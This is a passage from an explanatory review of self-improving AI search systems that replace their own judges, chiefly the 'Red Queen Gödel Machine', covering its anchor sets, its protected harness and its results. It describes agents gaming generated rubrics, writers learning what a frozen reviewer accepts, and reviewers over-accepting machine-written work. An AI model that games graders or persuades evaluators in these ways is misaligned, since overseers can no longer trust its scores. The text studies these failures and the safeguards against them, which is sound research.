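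The anchor did not prevent every failure. In the report task, some of the evolved skills gamed the rubric. A separate judge outside the search detected this, and adding one detector fixed the problem. Another judge, which had information about the task, then rated the evolved reports above the originals in 77 per cent of pairs, excluding ties. That judge was a model, not one of the people who would use the reports. The episode is still useful evidence because the designers had planned for this kind of failure and were able to correct it.

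### What outside checks change

The methods above differ most in what could reveal the judge's errors. The last column of the table lists the outside check each method uses during training or search.

| Method | What learns | What provides the score | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*, from Zhao and colleagues | Proposer and solver | Python's answer | The Python interpreter |
| CURE | Coder and tester | Test results | Tests the model did not write |
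| R-Zero | Challenger and solver | The solver's most common answer | None |
| R-Few | Challenger and solver | Agreement on synthetic questions | Some human examples |
| *Multi-Agent Evolve* | Proposer, solver and judge | The judge | None |
| *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* | Researcher and evaluator | The evaluator | Real questions and documents, a weak check on verdicts |
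| *EvoRubrics* | Agent and rubric generator | Generated rubrics | None required |
| RLCER | Agent and rubric generator | Generated rubrics | Correct final answers |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric generator and judge | The learned judge | Known preferences |
| Double Ratchet, from Zhang and colleagues | Skills and metric | Evolved detectors | Ten reference items and a held-out anchor |

These methods can't be reliably ranked by their published gains, because they started from different models, used different training tasks and ran for different lengths of time. The methods with strong anchors also tend to use programming and mathematics tasks, where a correct answer is easier to define, so the tasks may explain some of their success.

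Experiments that change only the training method are more useful. *DecoEvo* (2026) compares ways of improving written instructions for answering medical questions. In one version, score-coupled co-evolution, the agent and the rubric generator respond to the same internal score, so making the rubric easier can look like progress. The researchers also scored every saved version with HealthBench's fixed "gold" rubric, which the search did not use.

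By that outside measure, the score-coupled agent improved and then got worse, although its internal score was still 89.1 at the end. An agent with a fixed rubric generator eventually stopped improving. The paper's method, which uses separate scores to guide the agent and the rubric generator, had temporary setbacks but finished with the highest gold score.

Letting the judge change was therefore better than keeping it fixed, as long as the judge was not rewarded for being easy to satisfy. This is evidence against coupling the two scores, but not against co-evolution in general. It also suggests that a good design can delay or prevent some failures without outside labels during the search, although finding out which design had worked still required an outside measure.

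Some loops that use no outside data have kept improving throughout the rounds tested. *MM-Zero* (2026), for example, trains models that answer questions about images. After three rounds, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 54.1 per cent on visual mathematics, up from 50.7 per cent at the start, and average accuracy was still rising after five rounds. This shows that such a loop can help, but five rounds are too few to rule out an eventual decline like that of the score-coupled agent.

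In the audit of 90 studies described earlier, Chen and colleagues found 14 in which the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. Chen and colleagues call the resulting problem criterion drift, in which scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale.

Having a second model check the results only partly solves this. If the training judge starts scoring 20 points too high and the second model shares half of that error, it will overstate the improvement by 10 points. Chen and colleagues note that in the self-play study described earlier, judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. A test that runs code, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labels is less likely to share the error.

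Requiring every new judge to do well on the same human marks lets researchers compare the judges with one another, but agents' scores from different judges still aren't directly comparable. An agent that gets an 80 from a lenient judge may be worse than one that gets a 70 from the stricter judge that replaced it.

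## How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judge

The Red Queen Gödel Machine divides its run into epochs, and the same frozen judge scores every agent within an epoch. At the end of the epoch, a new judge can replace the current one if it does better on an anchor set of outside verdicts. The machine then discards the scores that no longer apply, to avoid mixing scores from different judges.

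In a blog post about the method, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare an epoch to a stage in a course. A good teacher sets a level the student can manage, keeps it there until the student has mastered it, and then raises it.

### A workspace of agents and judges

Each version in the archive is a workspace, a body of code that contains task agents, judges and a meta-agent. The meta-agent can rewrite any of this code, including its own. In the paper-writing experiment, the task agent is a writer and the judge is a reviewer, and the two can share code.

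In the starting workspace, each task agent or judge makes a single call to a language model, except the coder, which has some tools. The prompt contains the words "You are an agent", the task and a format for the answer. The reviewer's format includes an instruction to read the paper as if for a leading machine-learning conference and then accept or reject it. The search adds any checklist or marking scheme that a judge later uses.

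Iacob and colleagues give each judge its own anchor:

| Agent | Judge | Anchor for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Paper writer | Paper reviewer | Conference decisions to accept or reject papers |
| Proof writer | Proof grader | Human marks on Olympiad proofs |
| Coder on Polyglot | Code reviewer | Accepted and rejected changes to software projects |
| Coder on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark | Code reviewer | A balanced set of accepted and rejected patches |

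The coders also have software tests, so the code reviewer's verdict is an additional score. The writers of papers and proofs have no tests, so the frozen judge's verdict is their only score.

The frozen reviewer, a copy that later edits cannot affect, marks the papers from every workspace. Each workspace also contains its own reviewer, but that reviewer does not mark the workspace's papers, so a meta-agent cannot raise its writer's score by making its own reviewer more lenient. A self-rewarding language model lacks this separation.

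A workspace's utility averages its success over the tasks in each role, then over the roles:

$$U(a)=\frac{\bar p_1(a)+\bar p_2(a)+\dots+\bar p_K(a)}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of roles, and $\bar p_r(a)$ is workspace $a$'s chance of success in role $r$, averaged over the tasks in that role. If the workspace's reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time and the frozen reviewer accepts 30 per cent of its papers, its utility is 0.5. A 10-point gain in either role raises the utility by 0.05, so improving the reviewer counts as much as improving the writer by the same amount.

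### Search under a frozen judge

At each step, the system either creates an edited copy of a workspace or gives an existing workspace one more test. Like the Huxley Gödel Machine, it chooses which workspace to edit based on the success of each workspace's descendants. When it tests a workspace, it picks the role with the fewest results so far, then the least-tested task in that role. This keeps the average from depending too heavily on whichever role has been tested more.

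The system tests a writer by having it write a paper, which the frozen reviewer then judges. A proof succeeds only if the frozen grader gives it full marks, 7 out of 7. The system tests a workspace's own reviewer by giving it a paper from the anchor and checking whether its decision matches the conference's. By the end of an epoch, many workspaces contain reviewers that have been tested on papers from the anchor, and these are the candidates to replace the frozen reviewer.

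The meta-agent can read the task agents' answers on the training split, along with its predecessors' edits and reasoning. It never sees the anchor items used to decide replacements, which belong to the validation split. It is told that memorising the training answers will not help, and the separation of the data makes this true even if it ignores its instructions.

### Choosing the next judge

At a checkpoint, the system compares the current judge with the challengers that have at least five results on the anchor. Comparing their raw accuracy would favour judges that had answered only a few questions and been lucky. The system instead uses a cautious score, which the paper calls "best-belief". For a judge $e$ with $S_e$ correct verdicts and $F_e$ wrong ones, it is

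$$BB_{\epsilon}(e)=\text{Quantile}_{\epsilon}\big[\text{Beta}(1+S_e,\;1+F_e)\big],\qquad \epsilon=0.05$$

The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the results, if every accuracy seemed equally likely beforehand. Its 5 per cent quantile is the accuracy with 5 per cent of the distribution below it.

A judge that got 4 of 5 verdicts right and one that got 40 of 50 right were both correct 80 per cent of the time. The first judge's distribution is Beta(5, 2), and the share of it below an accuracy $x$ is $6x^5-5x^6$. That share reaches 5 per cent at about 0.42, which is the judge's score. The second judge's distribution, Beta(41, 11), is much narrower, and its 5 per cent quantile is about 0.69, so the second judge wins easily. It would also beat a judge with five correct verdicts out of five, which would score 0.61.

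The judge with the highest score takes over, but the current judge stays if there is a tie. At the end of the search, the system uses the same cautious score to choose which agent to return.

The rule reduces the influence of luck but doesn't remove it. A judge with eight correct verdicts out of eight scores 0.72, enough to beat a judge with 40 out of 50. If 20 challengers are each right 70 per cent of the time and have eight results each, the chance that at least one gets all eight right is about 70 per cent. The system would then probably replace a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time with one that is right 70 per cent. Giving the leading challengers more tests before the checkpoint would make this less likely.

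### Erasing the old judge's scores

When the system replaces a judge, it erases every score that depended on the old one. It identifies these scores by the list of judges attached to each score. The list includes judges that marked the work and judges that influenced how the system produced or selected it. The system keeps scores that do not depend on a replaceable judge, such as the results of software tests or a reviewer's record on the anchor.

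If the system kept the old reviewer's scores, it could rank writers incorrectly by the new reviewer's standard. Suppose the first reviewer accepted 12 of 20 papers by writer A. A stricter reviewer then replaces it and accepts 6 of the same 20 papers, along with 8 of 20 by a new writer, B. By the new reviewer's standard, B is better, with an acceptance rate of 40 per cent to A's 30 per cent. But if the system pooled both reviewers' results, A would have 18 acceptances out of 40, or 45 per cent, and would rank above B because the first reviewer was more lenient.

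Rescaling the old scores would not reliably solve this, because two judges can differ in more than strictness. If one gives more weight to experiments and the other to originality, no single conversion factor can turn one set of verdicts into the other. Iacob and colleagues therefore remove the old verdicts and recalculate everything that depended on them, including the pass rates of whole lines of descendants.

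The papers remain in storage, so the new reviewer can read them without a writer having to produce new ones. It reads a stored paper only when the search returns to that paper's workspace. Many old workspaces may never get new scores, because the search has moved on to better workspaces.

A system with several judges can replace each one separately. For instance, replacing the code reviewer does not affect a coder's test results.

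Erasing the old judge's scores doesn't undo all their effects. The workspaces in the archive descend from parents favoured for their earlier scores, and a line that the old judge rated badly may have had few children. If the new judge rates that line highly, the search has to develop it from where it stopped.

The same procedure works when the tasks change instead of the judge. In a version of the robot reward task described earlier, the first epoch uses the original walking task, and later epochs add larger and larger obstacles. A score from one version of the task is weak evidence of performance on another, so the system treats it like a score from a judge that has been replaced.

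### Why replacements become rarer

Every replacement may create work, because the new judge may have to mark again what the old one marked. If the system allowed a replacement after every test, the repeated work would quickly exceed the search itself. A run of 12,288 tests, the budget in the main experiments, could then require about

$$\frac{12{,}288^2}{2}\approx 75\text{ million}$$

repeated scores.

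The system avoids this by spacing its checkpoints exponentially, so that each one comes after about twice as many tests as the last. If each checkpoint comes $\rho$ times as late as the one before, and each replacement repeats at most all the earlier scores for that judge, the total over a run of $B$ tests is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho-1}B$$

With $\rho=2$ and $B=12{,}288$, this is 24,576 repeated scores, or twice the budget. The actual number should be lower because the new judge scores only the workspaces that the search revisits.

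With checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on, the run would have 14, the last after 8,192 tests. The judge chosen then would stay for the remaining 4,096 tests, a third of the run. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, since later judges should be better and would have more time to guide the search. However, a poor choice at the last checkpoint would affect the rest of the run, with no later checkpoint to correct it.

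### What the theory guarantees

Within an epoch, the system searches against a fixed judge, so the theory of the Huxley Gödel Machine applies. That theory's main theorem assumes an oracle that no working system has. Iacob and colleagues also prove, without assuming an oracle, that if the system tests all roles and tasks evenly, a workspace's overall pass rate approaches its utility under the current judge as the number of tests grows.

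This requires the judge, the workspace and the scoring rule to stay the same for the whole epoch. The system can freeze its own code, but the company that supplies the language model may update it without notice, and outside tools may behave differently from day to day. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the condition cannot hold exactly in practice, which is also true of other searches that rely on models run by someone else.

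Another guarantee limits how many times the judge can be replaced. Let $Q(e)$ be judge $e$'s accuracy on the complete anchor. If the system tests every candidate on every item and uses only the anchor to choose between them, each replacement must raise $Q$. With $N$ equally weighted items, this means at least one more correct verdict each time, so there can be at most $N$ replacements. A judge that starts with 35 correct out of 50 can be followed by at most 15 replacements, since no candidate can beat a perfect score.

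In practice, the system has to estimate $Q$ from a limited number of tests. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value, the new judge satisfies

$$Q_{\text{best}}-Q(e_{\text{new}})\le 2\eta$$

where $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the highest accuracy of any candidate. Since the current judge is one of the candidates, a replacement can't lower the accuracy by more than $2\eta$. The factor of two appears because the system may overestimate the new judge and underestimate another. With $\eta=0.05$, a judge that is right 76 per cent of the time could replace one that is right 85 per cent of the time, if their estimates were 81 and 80 per cent.

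Such losses don't have to accumulate into the gradual decline that statisticians call bio-creep, because the inequality compares the new judge with the best candidate, not just its predecessor. If earlier judges remain among the candidates and the estimates stay equally accurate, the judge in place is always within $2\eta$ of the best judge found so far.

The bound allows larger losses when the estimates are rough. In the earlier example, a judge with 40 correct verdicts out of 50 had a cautious score of 0.69. If those 50 items are the whole anchor, its true value of $Q$ is 0.80, so the estimate is off by 0.11 and the bound allows a loss of 22 points. Cautious scoring protects against lucky challengers, but it also weakens this guarantee.

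Iacob and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that all the chosen candidates are at least as good as their cautious scores. For $L$ choices, the bound is $1-L\epsilon$, provided that each choice has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of falling below its score. With $\epsilon$ set to 5 per cent, the bound for ten choices is 50 per cent. The 5 per cent limit also has to hold after selection, which is difficult to ensure. In the example with 20 challengers, a judge that was right 70 per cent of the time could win with a score of 0.72, and the chance of a winner whose accuracy was below its score was far above 5 per cent. The statistical Gödel machine is stricter about repeated choices because it reduces the permitted error at each attempt.

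None of these results shows that the agents improve from one epoch to the next. If the first reviewer accepts 60 per cent of a writer's papers and the second accepts 45 per cent of the papers by that writer's successor, the successor may be better, worse or no different. Tests provide a common measure of coders across epochs, but there is no such measure for writers of papers and proofs during the search. Iacob and colleagues therefore have a fixed panel of judges compare the best writer from each epoch afterwards.

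A more accurate judge isn't necessarily stricter, either. In the University of Cambridge news article *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Iacob describes an evaluation that becomes more demanding as the agents improve, so that "the bar keeps rising". The anchor alone doesn't ensure this. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects many good papers, a reviewer that accepts them will score higher on the anchor and may be easier for the writers to satisfy.

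### The adversarial pool

The system can also test its judges on the agents' own work to make them harder to fool. After replacing a judge, it collects the papers or patches that judge had accepted into an adversarial pool, and later judges earn credit for rejecting them. Iacob and colleagues use this method for reviewing code on DeepSWE and for reviewing papers, where language models tend to be too generous to machine-written work.

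In the version of the method from June 2026, the pool influenced the search for new reviewers, but human decisions alone determined which reviewer took over. In the latest version, the pool also counts towards replacement. A judge's score is now a weighted average of three parts: how well it accepts good anchor items, how well it rejects bad ones, and how well it rejects the pool. Written with simple proportions in place of cautious scores, this is

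$$J(e)=w_{+}A_{+}(e)+w_{-}A_{-}(e)+w_{P}R(e)$$

where $A_{+}$ is the share of good anchor items that the judge accepts, $A_{-}$ is the share of bad ones it rejects, $R$ is the share of the pool it rejects, and the weights add up to 1.

The choice of weights matters, as this example with invented numbers shows. The last two columns give each judge's score, first with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then with equal weights.

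| Judge | Good items accepted | Bad items rejected | Pool rejected | Score, pool weight 0.2 | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge | 80% | 80% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Challenger | 70% | 80% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Judge that rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The challenger wins with either set of weights, although it averages 75 per cent on the two kinds of anchor item and the current judge averages 80. The pool can therefore cause a replacement that lowers the anchor score, which could not happen if the judges were compared exactly on the anchor alone. With equal weights, even a judge that rejects everything would beat the current one. The anchor must have enough weight to discourage such a judge.

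The pool also changes after each replacement. Suppose the challenger takes over, and the new pool contains the papers that the displaced judge had accepted. The new judge rejects only 40 per cent of these, compared with 70 per cent of the old pool. With a pool weight of 0.2, its score falls from 0.74 to 0.68, although the judge itself has not changed. Any comparison of scores across epochs therefore needs a drift term,

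$$w_P\big[R_{\text{new}}(e)-R_{\text{old}}(e)\big]$$

which in this case is $0.2\times(0.40-0.70)=-0.06$. The term can be as large as $w_P$ in either direction, so a small weight keeps the comparison fairly stable but gives the pool less influence.

Because of this drift, the limit of $N$ replacements no longer holds. Three judges with equal anchor scores could replace one another in a cycle if each was good at rejecting only what the next one accepted.

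Another weakness is that nobody outside the loop checks what goes into the pool. The system rewards judges for rejecting papers that an earlier judge accepted, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them. This makes sense while most of the accepted papers are weak. But if the writers improve, the pool will contain more good papers, and a judge that correctly accepts them will lose credit.

Iacob and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy because they want a reviewer that is hard to exploit and gives the writers a demanding signal. This may be sensible, since a reviewer can agree well with human decisions on human papers and still be too lenient with machine-written ones. But it means only part of the replacement score is anchored.

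### The anchor as floor and ceiling

Iacob and colleagues call the anchor the system's "floor" because it prevents the judges from drifting into approving anything. How well it does this depends on the quality of its labels. If conference reviewers often accepted papers for being fashionable, a judge could be promoted for learning to recognise fashionable topics. A weak or biased anchor can therefore let the judges drift even when every replacement follows the rule. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that both the conference decisions and the Olympiad marks are imperfect.

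Reusing the anchor also risks overfitting. The system uses the same validation items at every checkpoint, so the more judges it tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well on them by chance. Scoring the chosen judges on a separate test split should reveal this, but only after the search has finished.

Even an accurate anchor can test judges on the wrong kind of work. The reviewer's anchor is a set of papers with known conference decisions, but during the search the reviewer grades papers written by language models. Those papers may have faults that are rare in human papers, such as a convincing description of an experiment that never took place. A reviewer can therefore be selected without having shown that it can detect these faults.

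A good anchor also limits the judges. It can bring them up to the standard of its labels, but it doesn't reward them for exceeding that standard. If a new reviewer rejects a paper for a serious error that the conference missed, its verdict counts as wrong, and the rule favours a reviewer that repeats the conference's mistake.

Iacob and colleagues propose to get past this limit by adding other objectives and using the anchor as a "guardrail" instead of the main target. Their first attempt, the adversarial pool, can teach a judge to notice differences that the anchor doesn't measure, but each new objective from inside the loop reduces the anchor's share of the decision. They leave open how far a system can go in this direction before the anchor stops being an effective guardrail.

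### What the agents cannot edit

The system includes a human-written program, which the paper calls the harness, that does not evolve. It runs the tests, records the results, tracks spending, determines when checkpoints occur and applies the replacement rule. The meta-agent can change its own prompts, tools and settings, such as how long its agents may run, but it can't edit the harness. This protection makes the harness similar to the protected verification layer that the statistical Gödel machine requires.

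The agents can still influence which judge evaluates them, because any workspace may produce the next judge, but only by producing one that scores higher under the existing rule. With no adversarial pool, that rule depends entirely on the anchor, so the standard for replacing the judge stays the same even if the judge changes many times. The Gödel machine also requires each change to satisfy the standard already in force, but it has no harness that is permanently protected from modification.

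Persuasive or misleading work can still fool the frozen judge, even though a writer can't access the harness to change its own score. The writer may learn what kind of writing the reviewer tends to accept. The harness will then record a high score for a bad paper, and the mistake can continue until a better reviewer takes over.

A human-written harness also limits how much the system can improve itself, because the system can never find a better way to schedule its tests or choose its judges. Iacob and colleagues write that letting the agents edit those rules would require much stronger guardrails than the ones in their study.

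## What the Red Queen Gödel Machine experiments found

The Red Queen Gödel Machine did better than a similar system with fixed judges in coding, paper writing, proof writing and robot reward design. It completed only two or three more coding tasks, but its papers were accepted almost twice as often. In most experiments, the two systems also differed in ways other than whether the judge could change, so the higher scores do not by themselves show that changing the judge helped.

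### The fixed-judge baseline

The main baseline is HGM-H, Iacob and colleagues' name for hyperagents that use the Huxley Gödel Machine's search. Its judge stays frozen for the whole run.

HGM-H develops one role at a time, so its paper writer and paper reviewer came from separate runs, as did its proof writer and proof grader. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops both roles in a shared workspace, which could help it even if replacing the judge had no effect.

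The Polyglot, paper and proof runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort for every agent and judge, including the judges that scored the finished agents. The DeepSWE runs used the newer GPT-6 Astra. Iacob and colleagues report two agents from each run of their system, a "specialist" that did best in one role and a "generalist" with the best average across all roles.

They ran each of these searches once, so their margins of error do not cover the luck of the search.

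### Coding

On Polyglot, the specialist and the generalist each passed 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7 per cent), while the HGM-H coder passed 116 (69.9 per cent). This three-task lead is weak evidence of a better coder. If the two systems' coders disagreed on only three tasks, and each of those was a coin toss, a given coder would win all three one time in eight. If they disagreed on more tasks, the same lead would be even weaker evidence.

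DeepSWE is a harder test. In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues explain that its tasks are rewritten so that a model cannot have memorised them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's coder passed 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks and the HGM-H coder passed 75.0 per cent. The gain is bigger in percentage terms, but it is a difference of only two tasks, 23 against 21 out of 28. By the same coin-toss reasoning, a lead of two would occur by chance at least one time in four.

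Iacob and colleagues also report that, on Polyglot, their system needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than HGM-H to find its best coders. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the count gives output tokens five times the weight of input tokens because they cost more. The researchers attribute the saving to the code reviewer, which by default needs a single model call, while a coding attempt takes many rounds of editing and running commands.

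On DeepSWE, the Red Queen Gödel Machine found a better coder than HGM-H but used more tokens to find it, 587 million compared with 429 million. The reviewers were more elaborate than in the other experiments and the coding attempts were much longer, so using reviewers may offer less of a compute advantage on large tasks.

### Whether the reviewer could have helped the coder

The case for co-evolution in coding is that the reviewer's verdict gives the search information that the tests do not. For DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues checked this by comparing every verdict during the search with the test result for the same patch (a proposed change to the code). The table lists all the reviewers except the original, in the order they first took over.

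| Reviewer | Score on the anchor | Failing patches judged | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 26 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 14 | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 37 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 33 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 25 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 7 (final) | 0.48 | 298 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

Every reviewer except the last accepted between 82 and 100 per cent of the failing patches. A reviewer's score is the average of the share of passing patches it accepts and the share of failing patches it rejects. The first six reviewers scored between 48 and 54 per cent, and a coin toss would score 50 per cent.

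A reviewer like the first one can do little to steer a search. If a coder improved so that 85 per cent of its patches passed the tests instead of 75 per cent, the share accepted at that reviewer's rates would fall slightly, from 96.7 to 96.3 per cent. The reviewer could also do little to reward qualities that tests miss, such as ease of maintenance, because it accepted nearly everything.

The winning coder appeared after only three of the run's 11 replacements. Until then, the judges were the original reviewer and, at most, the first three in the table, which together accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged. The replacement rule had worked as designed, and the score on the anchor had risen from 0.03 to 0.12, 0.19 and then 0.22. But this improvement did not carry over to the patches the search was producing.

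The final reviewer was much stricter than its predecessors. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19 per cent of the failing patches, compared with 85 per cent for its predecessors, and 47 per cent of the passing ones, compared with 89 per cent. It was still the best judge of the run, but it took over after the search had already produced the winning coder. The search used another 2.3 billion tokens after producing that coder and did not find a better one.

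So the reviewers' verdicts can explain very little of the two-task lead on DeepSWE. Iacob and colleagues suggest another explanation, that work on one role improves the other. In the Polyglot run, 90 per cent of the accepted edits changed code or infrastructure that both roles used. Of the 52 accepted DeepSWE edits that changed any code, 83 per cent affected shared code or both roles.

Some of the edits fit this explanation well. The first edit leading to the DeepSWE winner split the reviewer into two steps, one that looked up relevant code and one that had to support each rejection with a specific failing call. It also gave the coder a checklist of the task's requirements. Thinking about how a patch can fail may well have helped the meta-agent write better instructions for avoiding failure.

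Other edits needed no reviewer. On Polyglot, the specialist's ancestors raised the coder's tool-call limit from 16 to 40, told it to make one call at a time, and added a second attempt when an answer was unreadable. On DeepSWE, the winner's last edit let the coder add regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something, while leaving the existing tests alone. HGM-H produced the same rule without a reviewer.

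The fraction of edits that changed shared code is also weak evidence that sharing helped. If two roles run mostly on the same code, most edits, including useless ones, will affect both. A better test would keep both roles in the workspace but leave the reviewer's verdicts out of the coder's score. Iacob and colleagues have not published that comparison for coding, though they ran a similar one for proofs.

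### Paper writing

The largest gain was in paper writing. The writers worked from titles and abstracts from the collection that also supplies the reviewer's anchor. After the search, each selected writer produced 100 papers, and a panel of four model-based reviewers decided whether to accept them. The table also shows how often the same panel accepted 100 held-out papers written by people.

| Reviewer | HGM-H writer | Red Queen generalist | Red Queen specialist | Human papers |
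|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's review prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Published hyperagent reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% | 25% |
| HGM-H reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% | 45% |
| Red Queen adversarial reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% | 32% |
| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The specialist's mean acceptance rate was 1.86 times that of the HGM-H writer. One of the four reviewers came from the same run as the writers, so it might have favoured them. Without that reviewer, the ratio falls only slightly, to 1.7, with mean acceptance rates of 43.7 per cent for the specialist and 25.7 per cent for the HGM-H writer.

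The difference is also too large to be due to chance in which papers were chosen. Iacob and colleagues report a margin of error of about 5 points for each mean, which is too small because they count four verdicts on the same paper as four independent results. But the published hyperagent reviewer alone accepted 12 of 100 papers from one writer and 40 of 100 from the other.

It is less certain what the difference means, because no person judged any of the papers. The writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, so they could favor the same kind of prose. The last column also shows that, on average, the panel accepted the specialist's papers more often than it accepted real conference submissions. The starting writer makes a single model call from a title and an abstract, and none of the listed edits gave its descendants a way to run experiments. The panel is therefore much more likely to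 have been too generous than such a writer is to have surpassed the average researcher.

The edits suggest a mixture of causes. Some changed how the writer argued, requiring it to keep claims within the evidence and banning pleas for acceptance. Others set a longer target length, continued papers that had stopped early, and recovered papers the system couldn't read because of their format. A reviewer will reject a paper that breaks off halfway, so these repairs may have raised the score a good deal without making the writer any better at research.

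The HGM-H writer was also a flawed baseline. Its judge during the search was a reviewer using Sakana AI's prompt, and that reviewer accepted only one of the finished writer's 100 papers. With so few acceptances, the search had almost nothing to distinguish a better writer from a worse one. This problem is called disengagement in competitive co-evolution, and it would make any fixed judge look bad. Training a writer against a frozen copy of the HGM-H reviewer, which predicted conference decisions far better, would have been a fairer test of whether the judge needed to change.

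Most of the gain also came early. The generalist took about as many tokens to find as the HGM-H writer (44.6 million and 42.5 million) and had already reached 38.8 per cent. The specialist took 221.8 million tokens and added less than 2 points. The generalist writer appears to belong to the workspace whose reviewer was later displaced by the adversarial one. If so, the harsher reviewer cannot have produced most of the improvement, although Iacob and colleagues give it much of the credit.

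### Reviewers that accept too many machine-written papers

The HGM-H reviewer agreed with the conference on 88 of 100 held-out papers, the most of any reviewer. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's specialist and generalist reviewers each agreed on 84, the published hyperagent on 73 and Sakana AI's prompt on 63. The four-paper gap between HGM-H and the Red Queen Gödel Machine's reviewers could easily be chance, but these results don't suggest that co-evolution made the reviewer more accurate.

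The most accurate reviewer had a different fault, which was that it favoured machine-written papers. It accepted 45 per cent of the human papers and between 64 and 86 per cent of the machine-written ones, a rate 1.42 to 1.91 times as high. A writer whose score depended on this reviewer would therefore have found it easy to score well.

Iacob and colleagues used the adversarial pool to correct this. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of the human papers, and 29 and 31 per cent of the papers from the two co-evolved writers. The correction lowered agreement with the conference to 80 per cent, 4 points below the system's other reviewers.

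The pool seems to have selected this reviewer more than shaped it. Two kinds of instruction appeared early in the search. One was not to demand perfection, and to accept a coherent paper with adequate evidence despite flaws in its presentation. The other was to accept a paper only if its contribution, methods, comparison with earlier work and evidence were all sound, and not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". The pool favoured the line of versions with the second instruction.

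Iacob and colleagues describe the resulting reviewer as equally strict with people and machines, but equal acceptance rates are a rather indirect sign of this. If the machine-written papers are worse on average, a fair reviewer should accept fewer of them. The adversarial reviewer might also be accepting the wrong 31 per cent, and nobody can tell without human verdicts on those papers. The lack of verdicts also weakens the diagnosis of the HGM-H reviewer, since its higher acceptance rate would be correct if the papers were better, though that seems unlikely.

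Not all the model reviewers showed this over-acceptance. Sakana AI's prompt accepted 13 per cent of the human papers and at most 5 per cent of any AI writer's. The published hyperagent reviewer accepted the co-evolved writers' papers more often than human ones, but accepted the HGM-H writer's papers only half as often as human ones. The co-evolved writers may have learned something that appeals to reviewers they had not evolved with, which could be quality or persuasion.

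A side experiment on reviewing tried to cut the cost of the search by using Nemotron 3 Ultra, a cheaper model from NVIDIA, which employs two of the researchers and helped fund the work. Nemotron did the reviewing during the search, and GPT-5.5 wrote only the edits. The cost of finding a reviewer fell by a factor of about 13, with nearly the same accuracy on the final test. At the researchers' prices, the cheaper model accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The rest came from this run reaching its chosen reviewer after fewer tokens, which may not happen again. Nic Lane, who leads the group, called it "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge article.

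### Olympiad proofs

For proofs, each selected prover attempted 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three model-based graders marked every attempt out of 7. One grader was ProofAutoGrader, an existing system, and the other two came from HGM-H and the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The comparison also included a hand-designed prover that drafts a solution and repeatedly checks and corrects it. Its designers reported a gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad.

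| Prover | Mean score, all graders | Mean score without the Red Queen grader | Full marks, all graders | Full marks without the Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen generalist | 3.73 | 3.63 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen specialist | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% | 42.5% |

The specialist has the highest mean score only if the system's own grader is on the panel. Without that grader, it is level with the hand-built prover on the mean and well behind it on full marks. It still beats the HGM-H prover on the mean, by 0.4 points instead of 0.6, but gets full marks slightly less often. None of these differences is secure, because the standard error of each mean is about 0.4 if one treats the three graders' marks as independent, and larger if one does not.

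The system's own grader gave the specialist full marks on 12 of the 20 problems, while the other two graders gave it full marks on 8 and 9. The specialist may have learned during the search what this kind of grader scores highly. But the system's grader also gave the HGM-H prover about 0.4 points more than the other graders did, although the two had never been used together, so adaptation may not fully explain the higher scores.

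The grader may be right. In its most important edit, the meta-agent told the grader to credit proofs that differ from the reference solution or cite standard results briefly, because human markers do. Iacob and colleagues report that co-evolved graders were 9 per cent more accurate than earlier ones on held-out human marks, and that the search found its best grader with a third of the tokens that HGM-H used. The accuracy gain is the firmest result in the proof experiments because it was measured against human marks. If people marked the few proofs on which the graders disagree, their marks would show whether the prover also improved.

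An earlier version of the prover reread and rewrote every draft, which sometimes spoiled a sound proof. A later edit improved the prover by turning this step off by default.

According to the blog post, the proof results do "not all go our way". Iacob and colleagues expect that a longer search would overtake the hand-built prover, because the gains appeared late. This is possible. The specialist took 88.0 million tokens, four times as many as the HGM-H prover. They think HGM-H stopped improving because its frozen judge no longer gave it useful information, but one run of each system isn't enough to rule out an unlucky search.

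### Changing the tasks instead of the judge

In the robot experiment, where the obstacles grow from one epoch to the next, the Red Queen Gödel Machine scored 0.365 and the baseline 0.306, averaged over five runs each.

This is the only main comparison with repeated searches, so in that respect it is the best evidence that the system works. But the simulator measured performance the same way throughout, and only the tasks changed, as in *Absolute Zero*. The result supports raising the difficulty in stages and discarding scores from earlier stages, but it doesn't show whether a learned judge can safely be replaced.

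### What replacement did to the search

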